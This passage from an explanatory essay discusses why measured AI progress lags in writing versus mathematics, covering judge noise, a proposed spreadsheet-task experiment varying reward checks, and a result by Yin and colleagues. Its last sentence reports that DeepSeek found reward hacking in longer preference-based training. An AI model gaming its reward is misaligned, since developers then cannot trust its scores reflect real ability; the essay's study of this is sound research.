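Random disagreement makes real progress look smaller. Suppose a new model writes the better letter for 80% of prompts, and a judge recognizes the better of two letters 60% of the time. The new model then wins

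0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

of the comparisons. If the same model also does better on 80% of calculations, and the judge of those is right 95% of the time, it wins 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%. Someone who saw only these results would think that it had improved much more at calculation than at writing. Asking 25 judges for a majority verdict on each pair of letters would raise the 56% to about 71%, provided that they make their mistakes independently.

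If measurement causes the gap between mathematics and writing, the gap should narrow when researchers evaluate the same models more carefully, without further training. Nobody seems to have tested this for the gap as a whole, but some results bear on it. Scoring the attempts at the 2018 experiment on each requirement separately revealed progress that pass-or-fail grading hid. However, o1-preview lost to GPT-4o in OpenAI's vote on personal writing. Random errors in voting can shrink a real lead, but they alone wouldn't be expected to turn it into a loss.

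Biased judges can also make progress look larger than it is, as the judges who saw the rubric did in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. A more careful evaluation could therefore widen the gap between mathematics and writing.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test how much verifiability matters by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the check used in training. For example, they could collect 5,000 spreadsheet tasks from real offices and write a reliable set of tests for each. They would then train copies of one model, removing one of Wei's properties from the check at a time and putting the same effort into tuning each copy.

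| Reward during training | Property removed |
|---|---|
| Share of tests passed, available immediately | None |
| Preference of one expert whose taste others don't share | Objective truth |
| Share of tests passed, available a day later | Speed |
| Share of tests passed, with only ten checks running at once | Scale |
| Share of tests passed, with random errors added | Low noise |
| Pass or fail only | Graded reward |
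| Random numbers | All of them, as a control |

Every copy would then attempt the same new tasks and be scored with the full tests. The copies would have the same pretraining, investment and measurement, so none of these could explain a difference between them. The researchers should choose tasks that the model already solves perhaps a fifth of the time, so that pass-or-fail marks work too.

"Equal effort" should mean the same number of days for each copy when testing speed and scale, and the same number of attempts when testing the other properties. If every copy got the same number of updates, a slow check would only add waiting time, and the experiment couldn't measure any benefit from speed.

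A second test could measure transfer by having experts compare letters and reports that each copy wrote before and after the spreadsheet training, without knowing which was which. Repeating the experiment with a larger base model would show how much of the writing improvement comes from size. To test the investment explanation, the researchers could give equal training to two tasks with equally good checks, one lucrative and one that developers have neglected. If investment explains why lucrative tasks usually improve faster, the neglected task should now improve about as fast.

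Yin and colleagues have already run a small part of this design, and removing the answer key did surprisingly little harm. They trained two copies of a model on the same 5,000 mathematics problems in the same order, changing only the reward. The copy with an answer key reached 79.8% on MATH-500, and the copy whose reward model had no access to the answers reached 78.8%. On the AIME exams from 2024 to 2026, they scored 14.3% and 12.5%, respectively.

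But each run used only about 61,000 attempts, roughly 1% of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. The answer key might matter much more in a run a hundred times as long, given that DeepSeek found reward hacking when it trained on preferences for longer.
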